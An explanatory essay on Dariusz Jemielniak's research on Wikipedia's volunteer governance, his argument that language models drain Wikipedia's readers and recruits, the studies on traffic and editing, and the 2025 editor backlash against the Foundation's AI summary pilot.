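# Dariusz Jemielniak on Wikipedia, Volunteer Knowledge Communities and Large Language Models

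## Who is Dariusz Jemielniak, and what did he learn from studying Wikipedia?

Dariusz Jemielniak (born 1975) is a Polish professor of management at Kozminski University in Warsaw. He has been involved with Wikipedia for almost two decades, first as a volunteer editor, then as an ethnographer of its volunteers, and from 2015 to 2025 as a trustee of the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs the encyclopedia's servers and software and raises its money. In articles that appeared around Wikipedia's 25th anniversary in January 2026, he argued that large language models (AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini) depend on the encyclopedia while weakening the community that writes it. He also argued that this community has become too resistant to change, including to cautious uses of AI. Both arguments draw on his account of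 how Wikipedia's volunteers govern themselves, most of which he set out in a book published eight years before ChatGPT was released.

Jemielniak had studied people at work, mainly software engineers, before he began editing Wikipedia as a hobby. He told the interviewers of the Polish Academy of Sciences' *Antropologia internetu* (2024) that he decided to research it only after noticing how much time it took. On the Polish Wikipedia he became an administrator, an editor who can delete pages and block accounts, and a "bureaucrat", who handles tasks such as renaming accounts. He was also a steward, one of about 40 people with the highest technical privileges across all the Wikimedia projects, according to Pacific Standard's *Who Killed Wikipedia?* (2014). More than 5,500 editors took part in the 2015 vote that put him on the Wikimedia Foundation's board, according to Science in Poland's *Dariusz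 Jemielniak the Wikipedia board of trustees*. Trustees are unpaid volunteers who oversee the Foundation's work for three-year terms, according to The Signpost's *Call for candidates is now open* (2025). He has since left the board, and his opinions are not the Foundation's.

Jemielniak criticizes language models, but he also uses them and has some commercial stake in the technology. In 2025 he and three co-authors published a guide to using generative AI in academic writing and research, and he runs a small AI photography company on the side.

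### How Wikipedia works

Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger started Wikipedia as a side project of Nupedia, their online encyclopedia, in which experts took each article through several stages of review. By the end of 2000 the experts had finished two articles (Reagle and Koerner, *Wikipedia @ 20*, 2020). In January 2001 Wales and Sanger set up a wiki, a website whose pages any visitor can change, hoping to get some drafts from it. Within a year the wiki had 20,000 articles.

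Anyone can still edit Wikipedia, but few people do so often. Its editors are the volunteers who write it, set most of its rules and settle disputes about its content. In 2014 only about 3,000 of them made more than 100 changes a month to the English edition, down from over 4,700 in early 2007. Three policies govern what they may write. Articles must take a neutral point of view, readers must be able to check every statement against a reliable published source, and editors may not add original research. When the novelist Philip Roth asked for a correction to the article on one of his own novels, an administrator applied the sourcing policy and replied that Wikipedia needed a secondary source.

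Editors settle disagreements by consensus. When one editor changes an article and another reverts the change, the two argue on the article's discussion page, where others may join in. The argument ends when those taking part accept some version of the text, or when one side stops replying. Under official policy, a vote cannot replace this discussion. If the dispute becomes about conduct, it can go to an Arbitration Committee, a panel of experienced editors.

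The Foundation has little part in this. In Culture.pl's *Dariusz Jemielniak on the Board of the Wikimedia Foundation*, Jemielniak described the board's job as strategy, appointing the director and general control of the organisation. The Foundation can change the software and set the terms of use for its sites. It does not write the articles or the rules for their content, and it has no staff who could take over if editors stopped work.

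Editors release what they write under a free licence, Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike. Anyone may copy, alter or sell the text without asking permission, as long as they credit the source and publish any adapted version on the same terms. Wikipedia is therefore a knowledge commons, a body of knowledge that a community makes, governs and shares for anyone to use. Copying does not deplete this commons the way grazing depletes a pasture, but the labour that keeps it accurate is scarce.

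Developers of language models have good reason to want Wikipedia's text. They train a model by having it predict the next word in an enormous number of passages and adjusting its internal numbers after each error, so the quality of the passages matters. Wikipedia has millions of articles on almost every subject, in hundreds of languages, written in a consistent style and with sources. Hi-story Lessons' *Games with history on Wikipedia*, a teaching resource on historical disputes, notes that all of it, including the editors' comments, is open to machine processing. A trained model has learned patterns of words but has no reliable record of which article each fact came from. It can therefore give an answer that draws heavily on Wikipedia without attribution, and lawyers dispute whether the licence covers that case.

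### An ethnography from inside

Jemielniak published *Common Knowledge? An Ethnography of Wikipedia* with Stanford University Press in 2014. The Polish edition had come out a year earlier, under a title that translates as "life of the virtual savages", an allusion to a classic by the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski. The publisher calls the book the first ethnography of Wikipedia, but this overlooks Joseph Reagle's *Good Faith Collaboration* (2010). *Common Knowledge*, Konieczny's (2014) review of the Polish edition, makes a safer claim, that Jemielniak was the first Wikipedia administrator to write a book about the site and the first author of such a book to look closely at more than the English edition.

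He used participant observation, which means studying a group while taking part in it. For about six years he edited, argued, held office and reflected on the experience. Wikipedia keeps a public log of nearly everything its editors do, but in the 2024 interview he said that the tempo and order of an exchange matter and are often hard to reconstruct from an archive. He also said that readers have no obvious reason to believe an anthropologist, since the result is a story about someone who went somewhere, looked around and talked to a few people. For that reason, his later work pairs ethnography with the analysis of large datasets.

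Much of the book is about the gap between Wikipedia's egalitarian ideal and its informal hierarchy. All editors are supposed to be equal, with decisions made by argument, but Konieczny reports that editors without an account are treated worst, and that the standing of the rest depends on the number of their edits, their awards and the offices they hold. Jemielniak complained that a thousand minor corrections raise an editor's standing more than one perfect thousand-word article. Candidates for administrator go through a public examination in which the usual rules on civility seem to lapse, and those who pass are very hard to remove. Jemielniak thinks the ideal makes matters worse, because editors who believe in equality resent each sign of inequality, and some of them leave.

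The hierarchy works through mutual observation rather than command. Every edit and comment is recorded under a name or network address, and anyone can find it and bring it up years later, so experienced editors learn to write as though an opponent will one day quote them. *Reading :: Common Knowledge?* (2016), a review on a scholar's blog, quotes Jemielniak's comparison of Wikipedia with the Panopticon, a prison designed so that inmates never know when someone is watching. On Wikipedia, he writes, "everybody is watched by everybody else".

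This record helps to explain why editors can work with strangers. Jemielniak argues that they trust procedures, whereas other institutions rely on credentials. His main example is Essjay, an editor who had embellished his biography to look like an authority on religion and was then quoted in a New Yorker article about Wikipedia. After Essjay was exposed, Wales tried to curb such misrepresentation, but he gave way when other editors objected. Their objection is consistent with Wikipedia's reliance on procedures, though it looks perverse to an outsider. If a professor's word counted for more than a student's, Wikipedia would have to verify who is a professor, and most of its volunteers would have lower status. Editors instead ask for a source, which anyone can check, and look at how an account has behaved over time.

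Wikipedia's rules burden newcomers and also experts, who know their subjects but not the rules. Slate's *The Unbearable Bureaucracy of Wikipedia* (2014), which Jemielniak wrote for a general audience, opens with his own curt refusal of a request to change a username. The user had filled in the wrong form, and Jemielniak could have pointed to the right one, but it was not his job. By then the English Wikipedia had more than 50 official policies, totalling close to 150,000 words. Pacific Standard cites a study led by Aaron Halfaker, a research scientist at the Wikimedia Foundation, which found that more than 25 per cent of well-meaning newcomers in early 2006 were still editing after two months, compared with less than 10 per cent in 2011. The timing fits Jemielniak's account, but other things changed over those years too, such as the shrinking number of obvious articles left to write, so the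 figures don't show how much of the decline was due to the growth of the rules.

### The dispute over Gdańsk and Danzig

The book's longest case illustrates these habits. Gdańsk is a Polish port whose German name is Danzig. The English Wikipedia's article on the city dates from 2001, and editors began arguing that year over which name to use. The argument escalated in 2003 as new people joined. Jemielniak counted almost 1,400 changes to the article between January 2003 and February 2005.

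Hi-story Lessons summarises the four camps he found. German and Prussian nationalists held that the city had always been German, and Polish nationalists held that it had always been Polish. A group of pragmatists wanted whichever name appeared most often in English-language sources. The fourth group sought a compromise and kept withdrawing the most provocative edits. New facts could not reconcile the first two camps, and the neutrality policy was of limited help because editors still had to call the city something.

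The editors eventually held a vote, which their own policy discourages. About 100 people took part, and some used new accounts to add votes for their side. The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper, reported the result in *Vote on Gdansk/Danzig naming dispute closes* (2005). Editors voted separately on each period of the city's history. Large majorities chose Gdańsk for the years before 1308 and after 1945, and Danzig for 1308 to 1466 and 1793 to 1945. Danzig won only narrowly for 1466 to 1793, when the city was under Polish overlordship but German in culture. Biographies would use the name that matched their subject's nationality, and the first mention of either name would give the other in brackets.

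The voters also approved a means of enforcement. Wikipedia's three-revert rule stops an editor from undoing other people's work on a page more than three times in a day, and the vote exempted anyone who was restoring the agreed name. Editors who disliked the outcome could now lose an edit war even if nobody had refuted their arguments. The voters had agreed on a procedure for deciding which name to print, without establishing which was right for the city in 1600. A slim majority among a hundred volunteers has guided English-language articles on the subject ever since. In September 2019 an anonymous editor was still objecting, this time to the phrase "a Polish city".

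Jemielniak sorts such conflicts by how confrontational the parties are and whether they are equally committed to the rules. Two unflattering patterns are domination, in which the more stubborn side wins by outlasting the other, and stalemate, in which the argument drags on and produces little except archived rants. He admits that he often tired out opponents himself. Editors rarely want to revisit a question they have settled, so newcomers who raise it again find that others consider it closed.

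Jemielniak still believes that conflict improves articles, because opponents force each other to find sources. In the 2024 interview he named abortion, homeopathy and George W. Bush as subjects with some of the best-written entries. In *Making the Sausage*, The Wikipedian's blogger liked the chapter on Danzig but had become more doubtful that conflict helps, and thought good outcomes depended heavily on the topic. Neither gives figures. Matetsky (2014) notes in *Knowledge or unreality?* that after 13 years of edit wars, nobody knew how many had ended in agreement and how many had ended because one side gave up. Domination does occur, since Jemielniak reports practising it, but how common it is remains unknown.

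### What reviewers questioned

Matetsky, who had sat on the English Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee since 2008, already knew some of the incidents in the book and learned of others from it. He found Jemielniak's accounts accurate, but some were ten years old, and he wanted the book to discuss whether the Wikipedia of 2014 would handle a dispute like the one over Danzig in the same way. He also noted that the book opens with a case in which Polish arbitrators blocked Jemielniak for a day, and that readers who don't know Polish get only one side of it.

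The sharpest criticism came from G. Pascal Zachary, a professor at Arizona State University, in *Wiki-ki Yay?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Zachary thought Jemielniak was too close to his fellow editors, and too quick to treat the community's narrow make-up, more than 90 per cent male, as a social problem with no bearing on the quality of the knowledge. He also accused Jemielniak of confusing the organisation of knowledge with its production. Wikipedia forbids original research, so its editors organise what others have found out, and their success is poor evidence of a revolution in how people produce knowledge. The objection is fair, but it does not undermine Jemielniak's account of how Wikipedia is governed. *On Homo Wikipedius*, an academic review, makes the milder complaint that Jemielniak contests the way editors gain rank by volume of edits but does not follow through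 what this means for the project's ideals.

Other researchers have since tested Jemielniak's claim about hierarchy using methods that do not depend on his own experience. Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy*, examined data from 683 wikis and found that a small group of early leaders tends to consolidate power as a community grows. Jankowski and colleagues (2025), in *Templates and sovereignty*, compared several language editions of Wikipedia and found that a tiny number of editors decide which rules carry authority, in ways that shape consensus more than they record it. *Wikipedia: a self-organizing bureaucracy*, a historical study based on 118 conversations and interviews, found that power alternately concentrated and dispersed. Overall, the later work supports Jemielniak on who holds influence, but gives some reason to doubt that the arrangement is as fixed as he feared.

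### What the book leads one to expect

The book predates today's language models, so any lesson it holds for them is an inference. If an outside technology began to flood Wikipedia with plausible text, editors who already remove vandalism would probably treat it as more vandalism, and their first rules would be defensive. A machine would have no history of good conduct for them to check. But a community that ignores credentials has no principled reason to care who or what drafted a paragraph if its sources support it, so editors would probably argue about this for a long time. Whichever position won would be hard to change afterwards. A proposal from the Foundation would start at a disadvantage whatever its merits because, by Jemielniak's account, many active editors were already suspicious of the organisation.

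People have repeatedly and wrongly predicted Wikipedia's end since its first years, and Jemielniak himself remarked in 2014 that the forecast of a community destroying itself had proved wrong. But that forecast concerned quarrels among editors, which Wikipedia has many procedures for handling. It has almost none for dealing with a company that takes its text and answers readers' questions somewhere else. The licence permits this, and editors cannot use reversions or talk-page arguments to change a product outside the site. If fewer readers then came to Wikipedia, fewer people would have a chance to try editing, and the community was already losing more than nine in ten of its well-meaning newcomers within two months.

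## How, in his view, do language models weaken the encyclopedia they learn from?

Jemielniak set out his case against language models in two articles in January 2026, one in Nature and one in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. His argument depends on a cycle in which people come to Wikipedia to read, a few of them start to edit or donate, and their work attracts more readers.

Companies train their models on Wikipedia, and the models then answer questions that people used to look up there. The damage comes from these lost visits, since copying alone would do little harm and Wikipedia's licence permits it. In the opening of the Nature article, which Briefly's *The academic community failed Wikipedia for 25 years* reproduces, Jemielniak asks "why would anyone navigate to the source, let alone contribute to it?" With fewer visitors, fewer people notice and fix mistakes, and fewer see requests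 for money. If this goes on long enough, articles fall out of date and the companies lose a source that their products need. Summaries of the article by Briefly and in The Gentle Light's *Wikipedia at 25* describe the relationship as parasitic.

Others in the free-knowledge movement make a similar argument. Open Future's *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (2026), a white paper produced with the Swiss Wikimedia association, describes three successive "knowledge loops", tied to search engines, social media and AI. Search engines also profited from Wikipedia's text, but they showed a link, and people who wanted the article had to click on it. AI systems use the commons on a massive scale and give little back, so the exchange that sustained Wikipedia breaks down. Jemielniak puts more of the blame on academics and on Wikipedia's own editors. Dominik Landwehr, who wrote the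 introduction for Open Future, calls AI the greatest challenge the movement has faced but admits that no one knows how things will develop.

The argument is a chain, and the evidence for its links is very uneven.

### What the models take

Developers train language models on Wikipedia. Reeves, Yin and Simperl (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement*, note that OpenAI trained GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind the first ChatGPT, partly on it. Jemielniak also holds that models trained without Wikipedia give less accurate, less diverse and less verifiable answers. A clean test of this claim would need two models that differ only in whether their training text includes Wikipedia. Even then, so many other websites copy from Wikipedia that leaving out its pages would not remove all of its content.

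His argument also depends on this claim less than one might expect. If every editor left tomorrow, companies would still have their copies of the existing articles, but they would lose future corrections and articles on new subjects. Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, mention a further danger called model collapse, in which models get worse because developers train them on the output of earlier models. A shortage of new human writing would make this more likely, but it is a risk to future models and doesn't show how Wikipedia is doing now.

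Jemielniak's complaint that models answer "without any attribution" is too sweeping. It fits a chatbot that answers from what it learned in training, but Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its ordinary search results, link to a few sources. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) report in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* that Wikipedia is among the sources AI summaries cite most often. But someone who has already read the answer has little reason to follow the link, so Wikipedia can lose visits even when it is cited.

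### Are people reading Wikipedia less?

The most quoted figure comes from the Wikimedia Foundation, which reported in October 2025 that human page views were down roughly 8 per cent on the same months of 2024. It attributed the fall to generative AI and AI search summaries. To get this number, its staff had to separate human visits from those of bots, which are automated programs. In the spring of 2025 they had noticed unusually heavy traffic that looked human, mostly from Brazil. They improved their bot detection, reclassified the traffic from March to August, and found that much of the surge came from bots built to avoid detection. The decline appeared only after this revision. If disguised bots were also counted as people in 2024, the true fall would be smaller than 8 per cent. Comparing one year with the next also cannot show what caused the change.

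Other published counts show the scale of Wikipedia's traffic but don't independently confirm the 8 per cent fall. *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026), an analysis for the Pew Research Center that uses Wikimedia's own traffic data, counted 1.9 trillion human page views over the previous ten years, an average of about 508 million a day. It repeats the Foundation's 8 per cent figure without measuring the fall itself. Techdirt's *Wikipedia Grapples With New Challenges From AI* reports nearly 15 billion views a month, which is close to Pew's ten-year average. Jimmy Wales has judged the fall significant but not catastrophic, and the totals support his view. Other publishers seem to have done worse. Brandsit's *AI is taking readers away from Wikipedia* cites a Foundation report in which online publishers lost between 20 and 60 per cent of their traffic, with small sites hit hardest.

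Wikipedia had been shrinking relative to the internet for longer. In *Wikipedia at 25*, a personal essay, Henner (2026), a former chair of the Foundation's board, points out that page views have fallen by 9 per cent since 2016, while the internet has grown by 83 per cent. If Henner's figure and the Foundation's measure the same thing, nearly all of the net fall came in 2025. That timing is consistent with an explanation based on AI, but it leaves open why Wikipedia failed to grow along with the internet in the years before.

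An early study by Reeves, Yin and Simperl followed 12 Wikipedia language editions from January 2021 to January 2024 and found no fall in page views, visitors, edits or editors after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Six editions were in languages whose speakers could generally use ChatGPT, including English, Arabic and Swahili. The other six, including Russian, Farsi and Vietnamese, were in languages spoken mainly in countries without official access for most or all of the period. Page views and visitor numbers rose, but they rose less in the languages with access. This may mean that ChatGPT held back growth, but the comparison is loose because languages such as Swahili and Russian differ in many other ways.

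Lyu and colleagues thought totals for a whole edition could hide losses on particular articles. They collected the 1,000 most-viewed English pages of each month and focused on about 2,200 that editors had created since January 2020. They had GPT-3.5, the main model available to ChatGPT users in 2023, write an encyclopedia article for each title, and scored how closely it resembled the real one. If ChatGPT was replacing Wikipedia, the articles it could imitate well should have had the largest losses.

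After ChatGPT's release, Wikipedia articles no more than six months old that resembled ChatGPT's version had about 29,000 fewer views a month than expected from the trend in the other articles. This gap opened because views of the other articles rose, while views of the similar ones hardly changed. GPT-3.5's training data stopped in September 2021, so many of the articles it could not imitate were probably about recent events, which attract readers for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. The researchers controlled for each article's length and month of creation, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

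Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan have the strongest evidence, which concerns search engines rather than chatbots. Google made AI Overviews a default part of search in the United States in May 2024, but not in the European Union until early 2025. About 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while the German and French editions have most of their readers in Europe. The researchers could therefore compare the same article in two languages, before and after the change. They used monthly visits from external search engines between December 2023 and December 2024, for about 500,000 English articles with a German counterpart and 530,000 with a French one.

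Search visits fell in all three languages. In the German comparison, monthly search visits to the average English article fell by 15.7 per cent, from 4,222 to 3,559, while visits to the same articles in German fell by 10.8 per cent. Only the difference between the languages is attributed to AI Overviews. English kept 84.3 per cent of its search visits and German 89.2 per cent, and dividing the first figure by the second gives a relative loss of 5.45 per cent. The French comparison gives 4.82 per cent. So about two thirds of the drop in English search traffic had some cause common to the languages. Part of that shared drop may be seasonal, since the "before" months ran only from December to April. It would also include any effect of people everywhere turning to chatbots, which this method could not detect.

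The result holds up in most of the researchers' checks. They found no such divergence when they used March 2024 as a false date for the change. The estimated effect stays clearly negative as long as any later drift between the English and German editions unrelated to AI is no more than 40 per cent of the largest monthly difference before the change, which is a fairly modest allowance. A comparison with Japanese articles gives a much larger loss, 16.5 per cent, which supports the direction of the effect but shows that its size depends heavily on the language chosen. Google disputes the use of search referrals as a measure, according to Southern (2026) in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*.

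Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the loss at about 100 million search visits a month, little more than 1 per cent of the roughly 7.5 billion monthly page views that English Wikipedia gets by Pew's averages. Their estimate leaves out the further articles those visitors would have clicked through to, and it averages over many searches for which Google showed no AI Overview. Even so, the effect they measured in 2024 accounts for only a small part of an 8 per cent fall in 2025. The rest could come from the wider use of AI Overviews since then, from chatbots or from something else.

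### Do fewer readers mean fewer editors?

Very few readers ever edit. Techdirt reports nearly 250,000 editors a month, counting only people with a username who made at least one edit, and more than 1.5 billion devices that access the site, or about one editor for every 6,000 devices. Pew reports more than 600,000 active users on what looks like the same definition. Some of the gap may come from adding up the language editions, which would count a person who edits in three languages three times. Anyone who wants to show a decline in editors has to use the same count throughout.

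So few of Wikipedia's readers edit it that it matters which readers leave. Lyu and colleagues note that most people come to Wikipedia for something shallow, such as a quick fact, and a chatbot serves that need well. If editors mostly start out as people who read long articles closely, Wikipedia could lose many visits but hardly any editors. But someone who looks up a single date may be the person who notices that it is wrong. The studies of AI and Wikipedia traffic all use totals for pages, languages or months, so they cannot show whether the readers who leave would have become editors. That would take data that follow individual readers until some of them make a first edit.

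Researchers have mostly found little change in editing. In their summary, Lyu and colleagues report a greater decline in editing on articles that ChatGPT could imitate, but their results are weaker than the summary suggests. They estimate about seven fewer edits a month on new articles, which falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and almost no change on articles older than ten months. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026), a study of Korean Wikipedia, sums up earlier research as showing mixed effects on readership and muted effects on editing.

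*The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) covers the longest period, using English Wikipedia's edits from January 2001 to July 2025. Relative to article editing, participation has declined on the pages where editors discuss articles, write to each other, or make and debate rules, and a shrinking core of editors does a growing share of the work there. The researchers also tested whether ChatGPT's release had altered the number of edits, editors or new users on articles and on each of these kinds of page. They found some short-term changes but little evidence that it had fundamentally changed existing trends.

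This is evidence against Jemielniak's argument, but weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers compared discussion and rule-making pages with articles, and ChatGPT became available to the users of all of them on the same day. A loss that affected every kind of page equally would appear only as a change in the overall trend, which is hard to separate from the effects of other causes. The researchers also left out edits by people without an account, which is how some editors begin. The data end in July 2025, and Lyu and colleagues expect contributors to react more slowly than readers, so a decline could still come.

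Older evidence suggests that editors care about their audience. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite Zhang and Zhu (2011), who studied Chinese Wikipedia after the authorities in mainland China blocked it. Editors outside the mainland could still take part, but they cut their contributions by about 43 per cent on average. Jemielniak's argument depends on an effect of this kind. However, the block removed a large share of readers and fellow editors at once, and nobody knows whether a gradual 8 per cent loss of page views has a proportionate effect or none that an editor would notice.

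Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, has lost contributions to ChatGPT, but the analogy with Wikipedia is weak. Reeves, Yin and Simperl cite a study in which the number of questions there fell by 16 per cent after ChatGPT's release, with no such fall on comparable Russian and Chinese sites, whose users lacked access. Posting a question on Stack Overflow is a contribution, so the site loses one when a programmer asks ChatGPT instead. Someone who asks ChatGPT when a battle took place was probably never going to edit the Wikipedia article on it. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study in which Reddit communities got more comments, from more people, after AI Overviews began to affect them. They suggest that the links in AI Overviews made Reddit more prominent than it was in ordinary search results, whereas Wikipedia was already near the top.

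Language models may also bring in some editors. In interviews for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025), new editors often said the tools had encouraged them to start by filling gaps in their knowledge and giving them some guidance. Experienced editors said they had taken on unfamiliar subjects with the tools' help. All of these people did edit, so their accounts are not evidence about those who got an answer from a chatbot and never visited Wikipedia. Help with a first draft is also of limited use to newcomers who don't know the rules, and *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* describes newcomers who had to make consequential editorial judgements before they had learned how. Still, in Jemielniak's cycle people become editors only through reading Wikipedia, and these interviews suggest that some also start because of language models.

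He adds that the editors are ageing, which would make a loss of recruits more serious. His evidence is a survey from 2010, 12 years before ChatGPT appeared, and a single survey cannot show that editors are getting older. The idea is plausible, because a community that keeps its veterans and loses most of its newcomers will age. But English Wikipedia was already losing most of its newcomers by 2011, so if its editors are ageing, the process began long before language models could have caused it.

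### Donations and server costs

The link to donations has the least evidence. The Foundation relies on donations from the public and asks for them on the site, so fewer visits will probably mean less money eventually. But Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, Lyu and colleagues, and both teams led by Reeves measured visits or edits, not donations. As with editing, the effect depends on who leaves. Someone who checks a fact once a month may be less likely to give than someone who reads every day, and public worry about AI could even prompt some regular readers to give more.

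AI companies raise Wikipedia's costs even if no reader leaves. People tend to read the same popular pages, so the Wikimedia Foundation can serve these from a cache of ready-made copies. The companies' scrapers, bots that collect pages in bulk, also request obscure pages that are not in the cache. Those requests go to the main data centre, which is more expensive. Bots make up 35 per cent of page views but 65 per cent of the most expensive traffic, according to the Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*. Pew counted more than 88 billion page views by bots in 2025. *Mining the commons*, an article in Internet Policy Review, adds that the bandwidth used to download images and video has risen by 50 per cent since January 2024.

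Elena Simperl, a co-author of both studies led by Reeves, was more worried about scrapers than about the loss of readers. In King's College London's *Fears of Wikipedia's end overblown but challenges remain, warn researchers*, she said that their work, which found no fall in engagement, had not confirmed "the most alarmist scenario", but that the growing cost of scrapers could still threaten the way Wikipedia runs.

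## Why does he criticise editors for rejecting AI summaries?

In the IEEE Spectrum article, Jemielniak blames Wikipedia's trouble on its editors as well as on AI companies. He thinks the editors now block changes that readers need. Younger readers grew up with phones and short videos, he argues, and many people want a quick overview before they decide whether to read a long article. In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation proposed to offer such overviews through a project called Simple Article Summaries, but it backed down when editors objected. Jemielniak grants that some of their worries were legitimate, such as invented facts and the loss of editorial oversight, but he criticises them for refusing even a small, labelled test.

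Similar complaints predate language models. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline of Wikipedia* (2013) described a site that rarely tried anything new to attract readers. A year later, Virginia Postrel offered an explanation in Pacific Standard: editors who constantly have to fend off vandals start to distrust newcomers as well, and the culture slides "from dynamism to sclerosis".

### What he takes from Elinor Ostrom

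Jemielniak bases his argument on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel memorial prize in economics. Ostrom studied resources that many people share, such as fisheries, pastures and irrigation canals. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she described communities that had looked after such a resource for centuries under rules they made themselves, although many economists had assumed that users would ruin it unless a government or a private owner took charge. She listed eight conditions that the lasting communities tended to share, including monitoring by people who answer to the users, mild penalties for first offences, and a say in changing the rules for most of those affected by them. Wikipedia, with its public log of edits and its elected arbitrators, fits this description fairly well. Jemielniak uses her work to argue that a community which governs a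 commons can also grow conservative and defend its habits at the expense of the resource.

Ostrom's work supports only part of this. She did think rules were hard to change, because people have to spend time negotiating, those who do well under the present rules have reason to resist, and the difficulty grows with the number of people who must agree. A community that decides by consensus should therefore change slowly. But her long-lived communities survived partly because they kept adjusting their rules, and she did not find that they became more rigid as they got older. Her condition that people have a say in the rules that affect them also favours the editors, most of whom had no part in planning the summaries.

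Her cases differ from Wikipedia in a way that further supports Jemielniak's criticism. Fishers who keep a bad rule catch fewer fish, but editors lose very little by leaving an article too difficult for most readers, because they already understand it and the readers who give up on it have no say in the discussion.

Ruth McCambridge, in Nonprofit Quarterly, applied a different theory to Wikipedia, the "iron law of oligarchy", which holds that a small elite ends up ruling any democratic organisation. Shaw and Hill found that early leaders consolidate power as wikis grow, which fits this theory. But a small elite could adopt a new technology quickly if it wanted to, so the theory doesn't explain why Wikipedia's editors rejected AI summaries.

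### What the Foundation planned

The Foundation wanted to make articles easier to read. Its project page, *Simple Article Summaries*, describes most of Wikipedia's good content as long and written well above the average adult's reading level. Volunteers already write simpler versions by hand, for example in Simple English Wikipedia, but few languages have such a project, and editors have to write everything twice. The Foundation instead used Aya, a language model from Cohere, to produce short, simplified summaries.

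The Wikimedia Foundation discussed the idea of AI summaries with editors at the Wikimania conference in August 2024. The editors saw some promise in it but wanted clear labels on machine-written text and a way to correct it. In October the Foundation showed eight people a prototype with a summary of the article on dopamine. In December it tested summaries for two weeks on readers who had installed a Wikipedia browser extension. They saw pages with a summary 10,198 times and opened the summary 825 times, or about 8 per cent. Only 101 answered when asked whether the summary was useful, and three quarters of them said yes.

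The next step was a two-week pilot in June 2025 for a small percentage of mobile site readers, who would have to opt in. In the browser test, each summary had carried an "unverified" tag and stayed collapsed until the reader tapped it. The Foundation hoped that people would open more than 4 per cent of the summaries they were offered, without reading fewer pages or leaving sooner. It had not yet decided how editors would correct a summary, and planned to survey four language editions about this at around the time of the pilot.

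The Wikimedia Foundation announced the pilot on English Wikipedia on 2 June, and dozens of editors replied, nearly all of them opposed. Some wrote only "Yuck". A day later the Foundation said it would pause the launch, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash*.

Jemielniak writes that editors shut the experiment down within a day of its launch. Some readers of his article correctly objected that it had only been announced. The Foundation said it would "pause the launch of the experiment". Soni, Robertsky and colleagues (2025), in *Happy 7 millionth!*, a Signpost report, call the trial "upcoming", and Neowin's *Wikipedia suffers backlash from human editors over AI summaries, prompting feature pause* refers to plans. Ars Technica's *"Yuck": Wikipedia pauses AI summaries after editor revolt* also wrongly reported that testing had begun. Jemielniak's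 "within a day" roughly matches the time between the announcement and the pause. Soni and colleagues count 11 days of discussion before the team put the project on hold, which may have been a later and firmer decision.

It was also the Foundation that stopped the pilot, under pressure from editors. This correction weakens his story because editors did not stop a running experiment that might have been going well, but it strengthens his complaint because they objected before anyone could find out whether the pilot would work.

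### What the editors objected to

Many editors objected because the samples were bad. Soni and colleagues report that editors who checked the summaries from the December test found promotional wording and inaccuracies. The dopamine summary repeatedly used "our", which Wikipedia's style manual discourages. One editor suspected that the model was adding material from elsewhere rather than simplifying the article. If so, a reader trying to verify a claim in the summary might find no mention of it in the article, and no source.

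They also objected to where the text would go. When one editor introduces a bias or mistake into an article, there is a good chance that another will fix it. An opponent of the plan argued that the Foundation was giving the top of the page to a single contributor, the AI, which had a known record of errors and whose text nobody else could edit. The Foundation replied that it would never introduce summaries permanently without a way for editors to moderate them. But the pilot would have run before editors had that control, even though the editors at Wikimania had asked for it ten months earlier.

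The "unverified" tag was supposed to limit the harm, but it is unclear how much it would have helped, because the eight people who tried the prototype reported high trust in the machine-written summary. The Foundation listed this trust as good news, but it was a reason to worry for an editor who had found mistakes in the summaries.

Editors would also have to check the summaries. English Wikipedia passed seven million articles in May 2025. If comparing a summary with its article takes five minutes, checking one for every article would take about 580,000 hours. Divided among 3,000 people, roughly the number of very active editors in 2014, that is more than 190 hours each, and they would have to redo much of it as the articles changed. The Foundation never proposed to cover every article at once, and an article on a small village hardly needs a summary. Still, a model can write text far faster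 than volunteers can check it, and editors had already had to deal with AI-written articles. Princeton researchers found that about 5 per cent of 3,000 new articles from August 2024 had been written with AI, and one volunteer who reviews new articles complained of being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts".

The objection that Wikipedia already has summaries is weaker. Every full article opens with a lead section that volunteers wrote to summarise it. This works well on a subject like the Second World War, but in mathematics and other technical fields the lead is often as hard to follow as the rest. An editor, Femke, made this point during the June discussion, adding that the difficulty drives people to ChatGPT and that Wikipedia loses future editors as a result. Femke had also found that AI summaries on another site too often contained misinformation, and wanted an editor to approve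 each Wikipedia summary before readers saw it.

That project would have been slower but defensible. Another opponent of the public test seemed open to a trial among logged-in users who asked for it. The editors had good reason to refuse the pilot as designed, because counting taps and page views could not have shown whether the summaries were accurate. They had less reason to refuse every test, and Jemielniak's criticism applies to those who did. The errors the editors found are in text that a model had written by December 2024, and they don't show how often a current model would make mistakes.

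### Three earlier disputes

Jemielniak compares the summaries with three older conflicts between editors and the Foundation, and says that these show conflict leading to compromise.

VisualEditor is the best example for his argument. It lets people edit a page roughly as it will appear, without learning Wikipedia's markup code, and the Foundation switched it on by default for English Wikipedia's registered editors in July 2013. It was slow and sometimes damaged the pages people edited with it. Editors voted to make it optional, and that September an administrator changed the site's code to turn it off by default. The Foundation accepted this and kept repairing the software. By 2020 VisualEditor was on by default in most language editions. Both sides got some of what they wanted, though it took years, and the editors had been right about the defects.

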